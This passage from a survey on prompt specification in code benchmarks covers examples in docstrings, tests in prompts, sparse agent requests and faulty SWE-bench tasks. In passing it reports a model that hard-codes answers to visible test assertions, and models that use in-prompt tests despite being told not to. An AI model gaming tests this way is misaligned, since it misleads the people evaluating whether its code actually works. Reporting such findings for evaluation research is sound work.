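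The 18 prompts differed from the original in other ways too. GPT-4 had reworded all of them, and 12 also included details from the reference solution. Tambon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the missing example, which is plausible, but they don't report a prompt that differs from the original only in lacking the example. The prompts also included the rest of the class, so the models may have inferred some of the expected style from the docstrings of other methods.

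The second task, HumanEval's `is_sorted`, asks whether a list is in ascending order. The function must also return false if the list has "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". A reader might think this rules out two copies of a number, or only three or more. In the docstring's examples, the function returns true for `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]` and false for `[1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4]`, so two copies are allowed and three are not.

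All five models, GPT-3.5 and four open models with about 7 billion parameters, still failed with the original prompt, mainly because they mishandled duplicates. They wrote more correct programs when the prompt had no examples but said to return false if any integer "appears more than twice". Across the 18 rewritten prompts, the estimated difficulty was only 0.17. The new sentence stated the rule directly, whereas the models had to work it out from the original examples by comparing two lists. A stronger model might well make that comparison.

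Developers rated the sorting task as more difficult than the SQL task (4 versus 3 out of 6), but the SQL task was harder for the models.

### Examples for writing programs and for choosing them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, measured the effect of examples on the whole of HumanEval. Their method, CodeT, has a language model write many programs for a problem and also many tests. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group S receives a score:

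f(S) = (number of programs in S) × (number of tests they pass)

In practice, CodeT uses the square root of the number of programs, so that passing more tests counts for more. It then chooses a program from the group with the highest score. The idea is that wrong programs usually go wrong in different ways, so programs are probably right if many of them agree and they pass many tests.

Worked examples would undermine an evaluation of CodeT, which chooses programs using tests the model writes. The model can copy an example from the docstring into its tests, and that example may also be one of the tests that grade the final program. CodeT would then be choosing programs with the help of the grading tests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore removed all examples for their main experiments, then ran HumanEval with the original docstrings for comparison. The table gives pass@1 in percent for three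 versions of OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Single program, no examples | Single program, with examples | Chosen by CodeT, no examples | Chosen by CodeT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 44.5 | 58.6 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 34.8 | 50.2 | 60.4 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 65.8 | 74.8 |

The examples made little difference when each model wrote one program per problem (pass@1). With them, one model solved three fewer problems, another solved seven fewer, and the third solved one more. The examples helped when the models had many attempts, raising code-davinci-001's pass@10 from 60.6% to 63.0% and its pass@100 from 84.1% to 87.2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully understood the examples. The drops in pass@1 are weak evidence that examples do harm, because they amount to a few problems with one program for each.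 The researchers also used the most likely output for pass@1 but sampled more randomly for pass@10 and pass@100, which may explain part of the contrast.

The same examples raised pass@1 by 9 to 14 points when CodeT chose the program. A model has to interpret an example to use it while writing, but checking a finished program only requires running it on the example and seeing whether the output matches.

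Another experiment on contest problems measures the two uses separately. Adding one example to each prompt raised code-davinci-002's pass@1 from 27.2% to 29.3% on the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. Discarding the programs that failed the example then raised it to 43.6%. On CodeContests, a harder set, the corresponding figures were 0.7%, 1.0% and 9.9%. Current coding agents can run their own programs, so experiments that don't let the model do this probably understate how much examples help these agents.

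### Newer measurements

Tambon and colleagues removed examples to control the amount of information in each prompt, and accepted that this could lower scores. For this effect, they cite an undated paper by Changshu Liu and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Reason About Code?*, which appears to be an earlier version of *CodeMind*. The current version of *CodeMind* includes models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measures the effect by adding one randomly chosen grading test to a prompt that otherwise contains only the description, rather than by removing examples.

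Averaged over 13 models, the added test raised pass@1 by 0.9 points on HumanEval and by about 10 points on ClassEval. Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand suspect that the gain is larger on ClassEval because its descriptions are more ambiguous, as with the student records. A second run with different tests produced similar gains. The added test is also used to grade the program, but the program must pass all the other tests too, so memorising one answer would rarely be enough.

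The strongest models gained more than most from the example on ClassEval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 78.29% to 94.15%, DeepSeek-R1 from 72.44% to 90.98%, and o4-mini from 70.98% to 88.78%. Of the other ten models, only one gained as much. A capable model may benefit more because it can write the program once it knows what the data look like, whereas a weaker model may fail anyway. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o4-mini were already at 96.95% and gained nothing.

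The researchers treat these gains as a measure of how well a model reasons about running code, but on ClassEval the gain probably reflects missing information at least as much as reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of its second program for the student records does go through the test student by student. But the first program failed because the model didn't know the layout of the records, and reading the test was enough to correct that.

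Few studies since 2025 have removed examples without changing the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues removed them from HumanEval prompts and tested five open models, generating ten programs per prompt. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model fell the most, from 67.99% to 56.34%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 57.56% to 54.94%, and CodeLlama from 22.0% to 18.84%. CodeGen and InCoder, which scored 21.8% and 7.87% with the original prompts, each fell by less than two points.

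The same study also added one to ten examples from the unit tests, which lowered every model's average score. Llama 3.1 fell to 50.35%, below its score with no examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that four of the five models don't use examples effectively. However, they created one prompt for each number of added examples, so problems with many tests produced more prompts. If the average counts every prompt equally, it gives those problems more weight, and that alone could change the score.

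Removing examples lowers scores most on contest problems. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without examples on 105 HumanEval problems, 175 LiveCodeBench problems and 265 problems from the contest site Codeforces. It also tested a method in which a model chooses an algorithm and retells the problem as a story, with the constraints and examples worked into the plot. The figures are pass@10 percentages, so they are not comparable with the pass@1 figures above.

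| Benchmark | Original, with examples | Original, without | Story, with examples | Story, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.19 | 93.33 | 96.19 | 96.19 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.14 | 38.29 | 57.14 | 52.00 |
| Codeforces | 60.00 | 35.10 | 67.55 | 57.36 |

Removing the examples from the original prompts reduced the number of problems solved by three on HumanEval, 26 on LiveCodeBench and 66 on Codeforces. The parts of a LiveCodeBench prompt overlap, but the drop there suggests that the examples contain information the other parts lack. An example may show the exact input and output format most clearly, and it may help a model check its interpretation of a complicated rule.

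Removing the examples reduced performance less for the story prompts. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that a coherent narrative helps a model reason. But the story also reflects an algorithm chosen in advance, which can hint at how to implement the solution. If the model had seen the examples before writing the story, it could also have included their content in the story. Either could have reduced the loss even if the narrative form did not help.

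### MBPP's assertions

In MBPP, an example may have to supply even the function's name, as in the `check` problem described earlier. An assertion in the prompt shows the function's name, the order and types of its arguments, the type of its result, and one correct value.

Most of the benefit of including assertions seems to come from the first one. Austin and colleagues found that their model solved only three more problems with three assertions in the prompt than with one, and concluded that it was mostly not using them to work out what the program should do. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP was 67.13% with no tests in the prompt and 78.26% with one. Both results are consistent with the first assertion showing the interface and later ones mostly repeating it, but they don't show how much of GPT-4's gain came from seeing the interface and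 how much from seeing the correct output.

Evaluators differ in how they supply the interface. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) takes the function's name from the grading tests and turns the description into a docstring. One of its prompts begins with `sum_range_list(list1: list, m: int, n: int) -> int` and asks for the sum of the numbers in a list between two indices. The prompt specifies the name, the types and the order of the arguments, but not whether the sum includes the number at the second index, which a suitable assertion would settle.

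Chen, Zhang and colleagues also reformatted MBPP problems as HumanEval-style prompts, without examples. The prompt in *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) includes test examples and an instruction to use the same function names and input and output formats. A model may therefore receive the interface and some correct answers in one evaluation, only the interface in another, and neither if the prompt contains the description alone.

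### Tests as the specification

Some researchers put the grading tests in the prompt. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five models on the 148 hard tasks of BigCodeBench in their short Instruct form. The prompt contained the instruction alone, the instruction with about half of the tests, or the instruction with all of them. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

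| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 50.7 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 54.7 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.2 |

Every model at least doubled its score when the prompt included all the tests. Scores hardly changed when the prompt also told the model not to use the tests in writing the code, and two rose, Phi-4's to 56.8% and GPT-5 nano's to 52.4%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues were mainly interested in this result, and argue that models exploit useful information even when told not to.

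When half the tests were hidden, a program still had to pass all of them, so a model could not succeed just by copying the visible answers unless the hidden tests were very similar. Models still improved in this condition, which suggests that the visible tests conveyed requirements that also applied to the hidden ones. The experiment can't show which of these requirements were impossible to infer from the short instructions and which these fairly small models overlooked. Missing information wasn't the only obstacle, since the best model still failed more than 40% of the tasks when it could see every test.

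Tests alone are harder to work from than a prose description. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which the model receives only tests, and finds that models with low scores on it do well on matching tasks described in prose. The paper attributes the failures to weaknesses in following instructions and in learning from the prompt. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025) cites 2024 work on a similar task, programming by examples, in which a system must infer a program from input-output pairs. Language models were poor at this by default, and fine-tuning (further training on such problems) helped only when the training problems resembled the ones in the evaluation.

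Part of the difficulty is that many different programs can pass any given finite set of tests. In *LLM4TDD* (2023), researchers gave ChatGPT their own tests for problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice. ChatGPT's programs failed LeetCode's test suite on eight problems, and on three of those, the program had passed every test the researchers wrote.

A model can also pass visible tests without solving the problem. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes bootstrapping a model on MBPP, which means training it on its own successful programs. When the prompt contained all three assertions, the model began to write one `if` statement for each, which checked for that assertion's input and returned the expected answer. These programs scored very well because the same three assertions were used to judge correctness. Austin and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in 2021, but only occasionally,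 in a model that had not been rewarded for passing those tests.

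## Which information matters in requests to coding agents

A model that writes a single function usually has only the prompt to work from. A coding agent also has a repository, where it can look for much of what a request leaves out. If a user reports a crash without naming the file, the agent can search the code for the error message. It can also check the Python version and run the program to reproduce the crash. But the repository shows how the software behaves now, which may not reveal how the user wants it to behave. How much a detail in the request helps therefore depends partly on whether the agent could have found it alone.

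Agents do a lot of this searching in practice. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The agents typically read and searched files before editing them. They seldom asked for missing information. Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, stopped to ask the user for clarification in about 3% of turns.

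### What developers write

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used an earlier snapshot of the SWE-chat data to compare real requests with benchmark problems. They took the first message of each session, because SWE-bench also gives the agent a single request, and kept messages that asked for new code or for help with a bug. More than half of these 1,589 messages were not entirely the user's own writing. For example, Claude Code had produced 523 of them as plans, and other tools had added text to many of the others. Removing these messages left 718 requests, which they compared with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

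GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of each text into fields based on GitHub's templates for bug reports and feature requests. The table shows how many texts contained each field.

| Type | Field | Contents | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Problem statement | The failure, with any error messages | 99.8% | 100% |
| Bug report | Desired behaviour | What should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
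| Bug report | Reproduction steps | Steps or code that trigger the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug report | Environment | Operating system and software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug report | Additional information | Links, dates and other context | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature request | Problem statement | The requested feature | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature request | Motivation | The current problem or limitation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
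| Feature request | Additional information | Links, dates and other context | 29.6% | 53.4% |

A problem statement, alone or with additional information, made up 88% of the real requests but only 7% of the benchmark problems. About 87% of the real requests were casual in style and half contained commands, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal and most consisted of statements.

These figures come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, whom Baumann and colleagues call early adopters, and describe only how a session begins. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, so they may well supply a detail missing from the first message in a later one.

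A request with only a problem statement can still be long, because error messages count as part of the problem statement. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the four benchmarks Kim and colleagues measured. A few long pasted logs may account for much of the real requests' average.

### One task, several requests

To measure the effect of the missing fields, Kim and colleagues turned benchmark problems into task families, which are sets of requests for the same task with the same repository, hidden tests and gold patch. They first assigned each sentence of the original problem to a field without changing its wording. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the fields in the casual, direct style of the real requests, leaving code, error messages and file paths intact. An evaluator can combine the fields in any way, for example by giving an agent the problem and the desired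 behaviour but no reproduction steps.

In one of the shortened requests, the agent must fix a duplicate-term error that different casing causes in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The request includes Sphinx's warning about the term "mysql", and an agent can use this warning to find the relevant code. However, the request doesn't specify whether "MySQL" and "mysql" should become separate glossary entries or one entry that no longer causes a warning.

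A family needs text for every field, but only 302 of the 1,229 problems had text for all of them. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers copied from the agent's software environment. After quality checks, they had 381 families, 192 for bug reports and 189 for feature requests. They chose one version of each task so that the set matched the mix of fields in real requests. About three-quarters of the tasks had only a problem statement, and the rest included additional information.

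Seven models attempted both the original problems and the realistic versions, three times each. All used the same simple agent software, which let them run shell commands for up to 100 steps. The table gives resolution rates in percent and changes in percentage points, calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change on bug reports | Change on feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
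| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average fall was 6.4 points. For six of the models, the cost per task also rose by an average of 6.2%, and the number of steps by 1.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents explored more to make up for the missing information. If so, they explored only slightly more, since 1.8% is about one extra step per task. The agents may not have detected that information was missing, or the repository may not have contained that information.

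The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second and overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. The evidence for this change is weak. In the table, MiMo goes from 1.0 point behind Qwen to 0.5 points ahead. Kim and colleagues report a larger shift of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), but they counted a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They also tested only this pair out of 21 possible ones, without correcting for having selected it.

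### The value of each field

The researchers next removed one field at a time and tested the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. The table shows the four models' average resolution rate on the 192 bug reports.

| Contents of the bug report | Resolution rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 56.2 |
| All five fields, in casual style | 56.2 |
| Without additional information | 54.5 |
| Also without environment details | 55.2 |
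| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4 |
| Problem statement only | 46.4 |

Removing the first three fields lowered the rate by 1.8 points in total, and none of these steps produced a statistically significant drop for any model. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered it by a further 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. Kim and colleagues also tested this field in other combinations with the two DeepSeek models, and adding it raised the rate by 6 to 10 points each time.

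For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered the average by 3.4 points. Most of this came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost 1.8 to 2.8. The confidence interval for the average effect barely excludes zero, and a separate test that allows for differences between repositories gives p = 0.076, so the finding about motivation is much less certain than the one about desired behaviour.

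Changing only the style made no difference on average for bug reports and lowered results by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight individual comparisons was significant. This agrees with Lucchetti and colleagues' earlier finding, at a different scale, that most changes of terminology in students' prompts had little effect.

Agents probably gained little from the environment details because they could look them up. For roughly half of the bug reports, the researchers had copied these details from the agent's own working environment. Reproduction steps also brought little benefit, even when the desired behaviour was missing and sample code could have hinted at the intended result. By a rough calculation from the published differences, adding reproduction steps to a bare problem statement changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate by about −0.2 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about +2.3.

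The value of the desired behaviour is harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues merged SWE-Bench Pro's list of test-based requirements with the problem statement before sorting the sentences into fields. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report can therefore remove requirements that the hidden tests check, and even an agent that programs well may then fail. The published averages combine the two benchmarks, so they don't show how much of the 8-point loss came from these missing requirements.

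In feature requests, the description of what the software should do is part of the problem statement and stays in every version. Kim and colleagues think this explains why the motivation had a smaller effect. It would also explain why feature requests lost less than bug reports in the main experiment.

### Error messages and unclear targets

A second experiment produced a different order of importance. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues without one to three kinds of information. They ran an agent based on Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, on 700 of the shortened issues. Its success rate was 43.8% with the full issues and 23.7% with the shortened ones, a fall about three times as large as the average in RealSWE.

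Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success from which kinds of information were present. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each kind changes the prediction, averaged over different combinations of the others. Error information had the highest value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the order only as a trend.

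The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest, because RealSWE never removed error messages. It counts them as part of the problem statement, which every request contains. An error message and a reproduction script can partly replace each other, since running the script produces the message. Agents in RealSWE may have needed the script less because they still had the message.

The implementation details in the second study included guidance such as which functions to change. These are implementation hints, so their value doesn't show that the original issues lacked requirements.

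For some tasks, the most important detail is which object the agent should act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on DevOps work (deploying and maintaining software systems). In each of its 69 task families, the environment and the safe action stay fixed while the clarity of the instruction varies. An unclear target was the main reason that agents acted on the wrong thing, and cues about how much damage an action could do had little effect. Searching doesn't always identify the target. For example, an agent can list every server, but the list may not show which one the user meant.

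Improving a request has no visible effect when an agent would solve the task, or fail it, either way. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed recorded attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-480B at 45,769 tasks. The model solved half of the tasks in every attempt and failed a third in every attempt. The best predictors of success were how scattered the gold patch's edits were and the size of the repository. Features of the prompt's language became prominent only for tasks of middling difficulty. These features measured length, sentence structure and grammatical ambiguity, so the study shows little about the effect of leaving out a requirement.

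### The case for sparse requests

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, argues that benchmarks should use requests as developers write them. Its private benchmark, CursorBench, draws on its own engineers' sessions. A tool traces committed code back to the request that led to it, which gives Cursor a real prompt and a reference solution. According to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, while the medians for public benchmarks range from 1,185 to 3,055. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart.

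Naman Jain argues in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that most requests allow several good solutions, but many public benchmarks accept only a narrow set. They either reject sound alternatives or add artificial requirements until only the expected solution fits. He thinks both approaches misrepresent how well an agent performs. The technical report adds that very explicit prompts remove the work of interpreting what a user wants. On this view, benchmarks with such prompts are easier than the actual job, which includes that interpretation.

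Cursor also argues that its benchmark separates models better. The technical report notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 73.3% and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller gap than on broader sets of tasks. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's measurements of live use more closely than public benchmarks do. This evidence is relevant, but Cursor sells one of the models it ranked, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard.

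A short request may also contain more information than its length suggests. In one CursorBench example, a user complains that a job reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The message is a few lines long, but it links to 35 lines of a file and to the production logs. The agent must still discover that a fault in a build tool caused the error from an earlier attempt to persist.

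*Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the same habit among experienced developers, who name classes, functions and paths that an agent can find with a text search. Its benchmark removes these names to test whether an agent can find the right files from a description of the symptoms. Its prompts are therefore harder than many real ones and represent a user who doesn't know where the problem is.

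### Several changes at once

The main objection to using CursorBench as evidence about sparse requests is that it differs from public benchmarks in many other ways. Its changes are larger, its code is different, and AI agents do the grading. The mix of tasks has also changed, as Cursor lists additions such as code review, planning and long projects in successive versions. The highest score on version 4.1 is 65.4%, by Gemini 4 Neon, but that score doesn't show how many of the failures a longer request would have prevented.

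Kim and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks built from real sessions, and a related one to *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang. *Saving SWE-Bench* uses patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite existing repository tasks as user-style requests. An evaluator can then compare scores on the original, more formal descriptions with scores on the rewritten ones. But the rewriting changes several properties of a description at once, so a lower score doesn't show whether a missing requirement, a missing hint or the new style was responsible. RealSWE separates these effects by changing one field at a time.

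RealSWE is limited as a test of realistic use. None of the seven models Kim and colleagues tested was among the strongest at the time, and they name GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as untested. The tasks were also unusual because every field had to be present. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected problems in their original form but 63.0% of the excluded ones. Contamination may have reduced the measured loss, because a model that has memorised a gold patch can reproduce the desired behaviour even if the prompt leaves it out.

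RealSWE's requests match real ones in their mix of fields, but they may not be paired with tasks realistically. A developer might write one line for a simple fix and several paragraphs for a difficult one, whereas RealSWE uses sparse requests for all its tasks. It also gives the agent only one request per task, although a real user could reply to the agent.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, restored the conversation and tested newer models. They used recorded sessions to build simulated users, which reply to a new agent according to what the original user wanted. Five models attempted 58 tasks once each. The score for a task was

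score = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of follow-up messages from the real and simulated users. An agent therefore scores higher if it needs less correction.

On the 32 tasks with brief opening requests, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Sol ranked third. On the 26 tasks with detailed ones, the two models swapped places. The Claude models met more goals when the requests were brief. When the requests were detailed, all the models met a similar number of goals, and the GPT models needed fewer messages. But the two groups contain different tasks, so something other than the length or detail of the request could have caused the reversal.

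The grading also affects whether a sparse request is a reasonable test. CursorBench pairs its short requests with graders meant to accept different solutions, and the graders in ExpertCrowd-SWE give partial credit. But RealSWE keeps the original hidden tests after removing part of the text that described what they check. In the Sphinx example, an agent that merges the two spellings into one entry may follow the shortened request and still fail a test that requires two.

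## Tasks made artificially hard by requirements the prompt leaves out

RealSWE deliberately creates a mismatch between prompt and tests, but many benchmark tasks have the same mismatch by accident. Their tests check for something the prompt never mentions, so models fail even when the programming is easy.

### What a benchmark keeps of a discussion

A developer who fixes a problem on GitHub usually submits a pull request, which is a proposed code change, often with new tests. To turn it into a benchmark task, researchers use the opening text of the linked issue as the prompt and the new tests to grade the answer. They leave out the comments on the issue and the pull request, where the people involved may have decided what the change should do.

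In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports in an issue that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires the function to warn that the parameter is deprecated (due for removal in a later version), and the warning must match a two-sentence message. According to OpenAI, the developers settled on this message while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the issue can't tell whether to make the parameter work, remove it or add a warning, and it has almost no chance of writing the same message.

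In the original project, the tests' author had already written the fix and wanted to confirm that it worked, so the tests could rely on any name or message in it. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, for example, the issue calls for an error that identifies the missing columns, but the test accepts only one exact wording.

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared the issue, the discussion and the pull request for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 12 tasks, the reporter supplied necessary details only in the discussion. In 6, the pull request dealt with a new problem raised in the discussion, and in 12, it resolved several issues although the prompt describes only one. They counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information. This criterion makes the count more objective but probably too low, since a maintainer who knows the project may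 fill a gap without asking. They found some mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%), but these include 30 in which the pull request itself was faulty or incomplete.

### The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, and three developers rated each task. In its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, OpenAI asked them to imagine an engineer who has the issue text and full access to the code but can't ask for clarification, and told them not to read the discussion below the issue. They rated the description and the tests on a scale from 0 to 3.

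| Rating | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | They cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation | They may miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague and leaves room for ambiguity | They may miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or broad, or look for something other than the issue |

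OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three developers gave its description or its tests a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions, 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. At least 31% of the tasks therefore had both faults. About 540 tasks passed, and OpenAI selected 500 of them, keeping as many of the harder ones as possible.

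These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unfair, because one severe rating was enough to remove a task. OpenAI accepted this to be more confident in the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many impossible tasks and didn't just make the benchmark easier.

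### Faults among the tasks models failed

The screening missed many faults. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a second team checked every fault they reported. Of those tasks, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose the ones where faults were most likely. The other 362 may also contain faults that didn't stop o3 from solving them, so 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, is better read as a minimum. That is already well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

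In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests enforced implementation details. In 26, they checked functionality that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 shows how an implementation detail can cause a failure. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. According to the issue, pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code that state what type a value should have. If the code declares that `a` is a string, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

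The developer who fixed this issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it. The issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import raises an error, so none of the tests can run and the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct. A test that checked only the finished diagram would accept either name.

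In sympy-18199, the tests require additional behaviour. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17.

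The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and the tests cover all three. According to its description, the function now supports composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime), a requirement missing from the prompt. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem described in the prompt but failed the tests for the other two. The benchmark must either add the extra behaviour to the prompt or drop the tests for it. Making the tests more tolerant would not help, because the extra behaviour is real functionality.

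Wang and colleagues also found more mismatches among tasks that agents failed. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 41.2% had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. They note that this correlation doesn't prove the mismatches caused the failures.

### Four kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose prompts include requirements based on the tests. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

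An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Agents based on Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

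OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four types.

| Fault | Meaning | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test enforces an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't state | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and a reader can't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
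| Low-coverage test | The test checks too little, so incomplete changes pass | Too high |

In the February audit, "narrow tests" meant overly strict tests, as in the Pylint task, and "wide tests" meant underspecified prompts, as in the SymPy task.

Extra detail in a prompt helps only if it agrees with the tests. In an example from OpenAI, the prompt describes a method that writes table-of-contents entries in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language. The prompt specifies the spacing exactly and includes an example that starts with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the prompt fails.

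*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes low-coverage tests in a task that adds a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a program can pass them even if its function for saving data does nothing and its function for reading data always reports failure.

Estimates of how many tasks are faulty depend on what an audit counts as a fault. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but in about half of those 480, the main defect was in the grading software or the environment. An unstated requirement was the main defect in 141 tasks, or 19% of the 731.

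OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models. This would avoid prompts taken from only part of a conversation, but the writers could still leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose creators wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. It found at least one ambiguous requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks (25.7%), meaning one that the prompt didn't state and that most of the otherwise successful models skipped. Because *TestJack* found these requirements with its own additional tests, the omissions show that the prompts are incomplete but don't necessarily lower DeepSWE scores.

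### What an agent can infer from the repository

An omission is unfair only if the agent can't reasonably work out the missing detail. Suppose a prompt asks for a new function and doesn't say which error it should raise for invalid input. If every similar function in the repository raises a `ValueError`, the agent can follow that convention. OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to each task's repository and environment so they could separate gaps like this from unfair ones. The agents could read nearby code, run tests and compare how models had failed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) similarly counts a task as underspecified if its description leaves out necessary information that can be inferred only from the patches.

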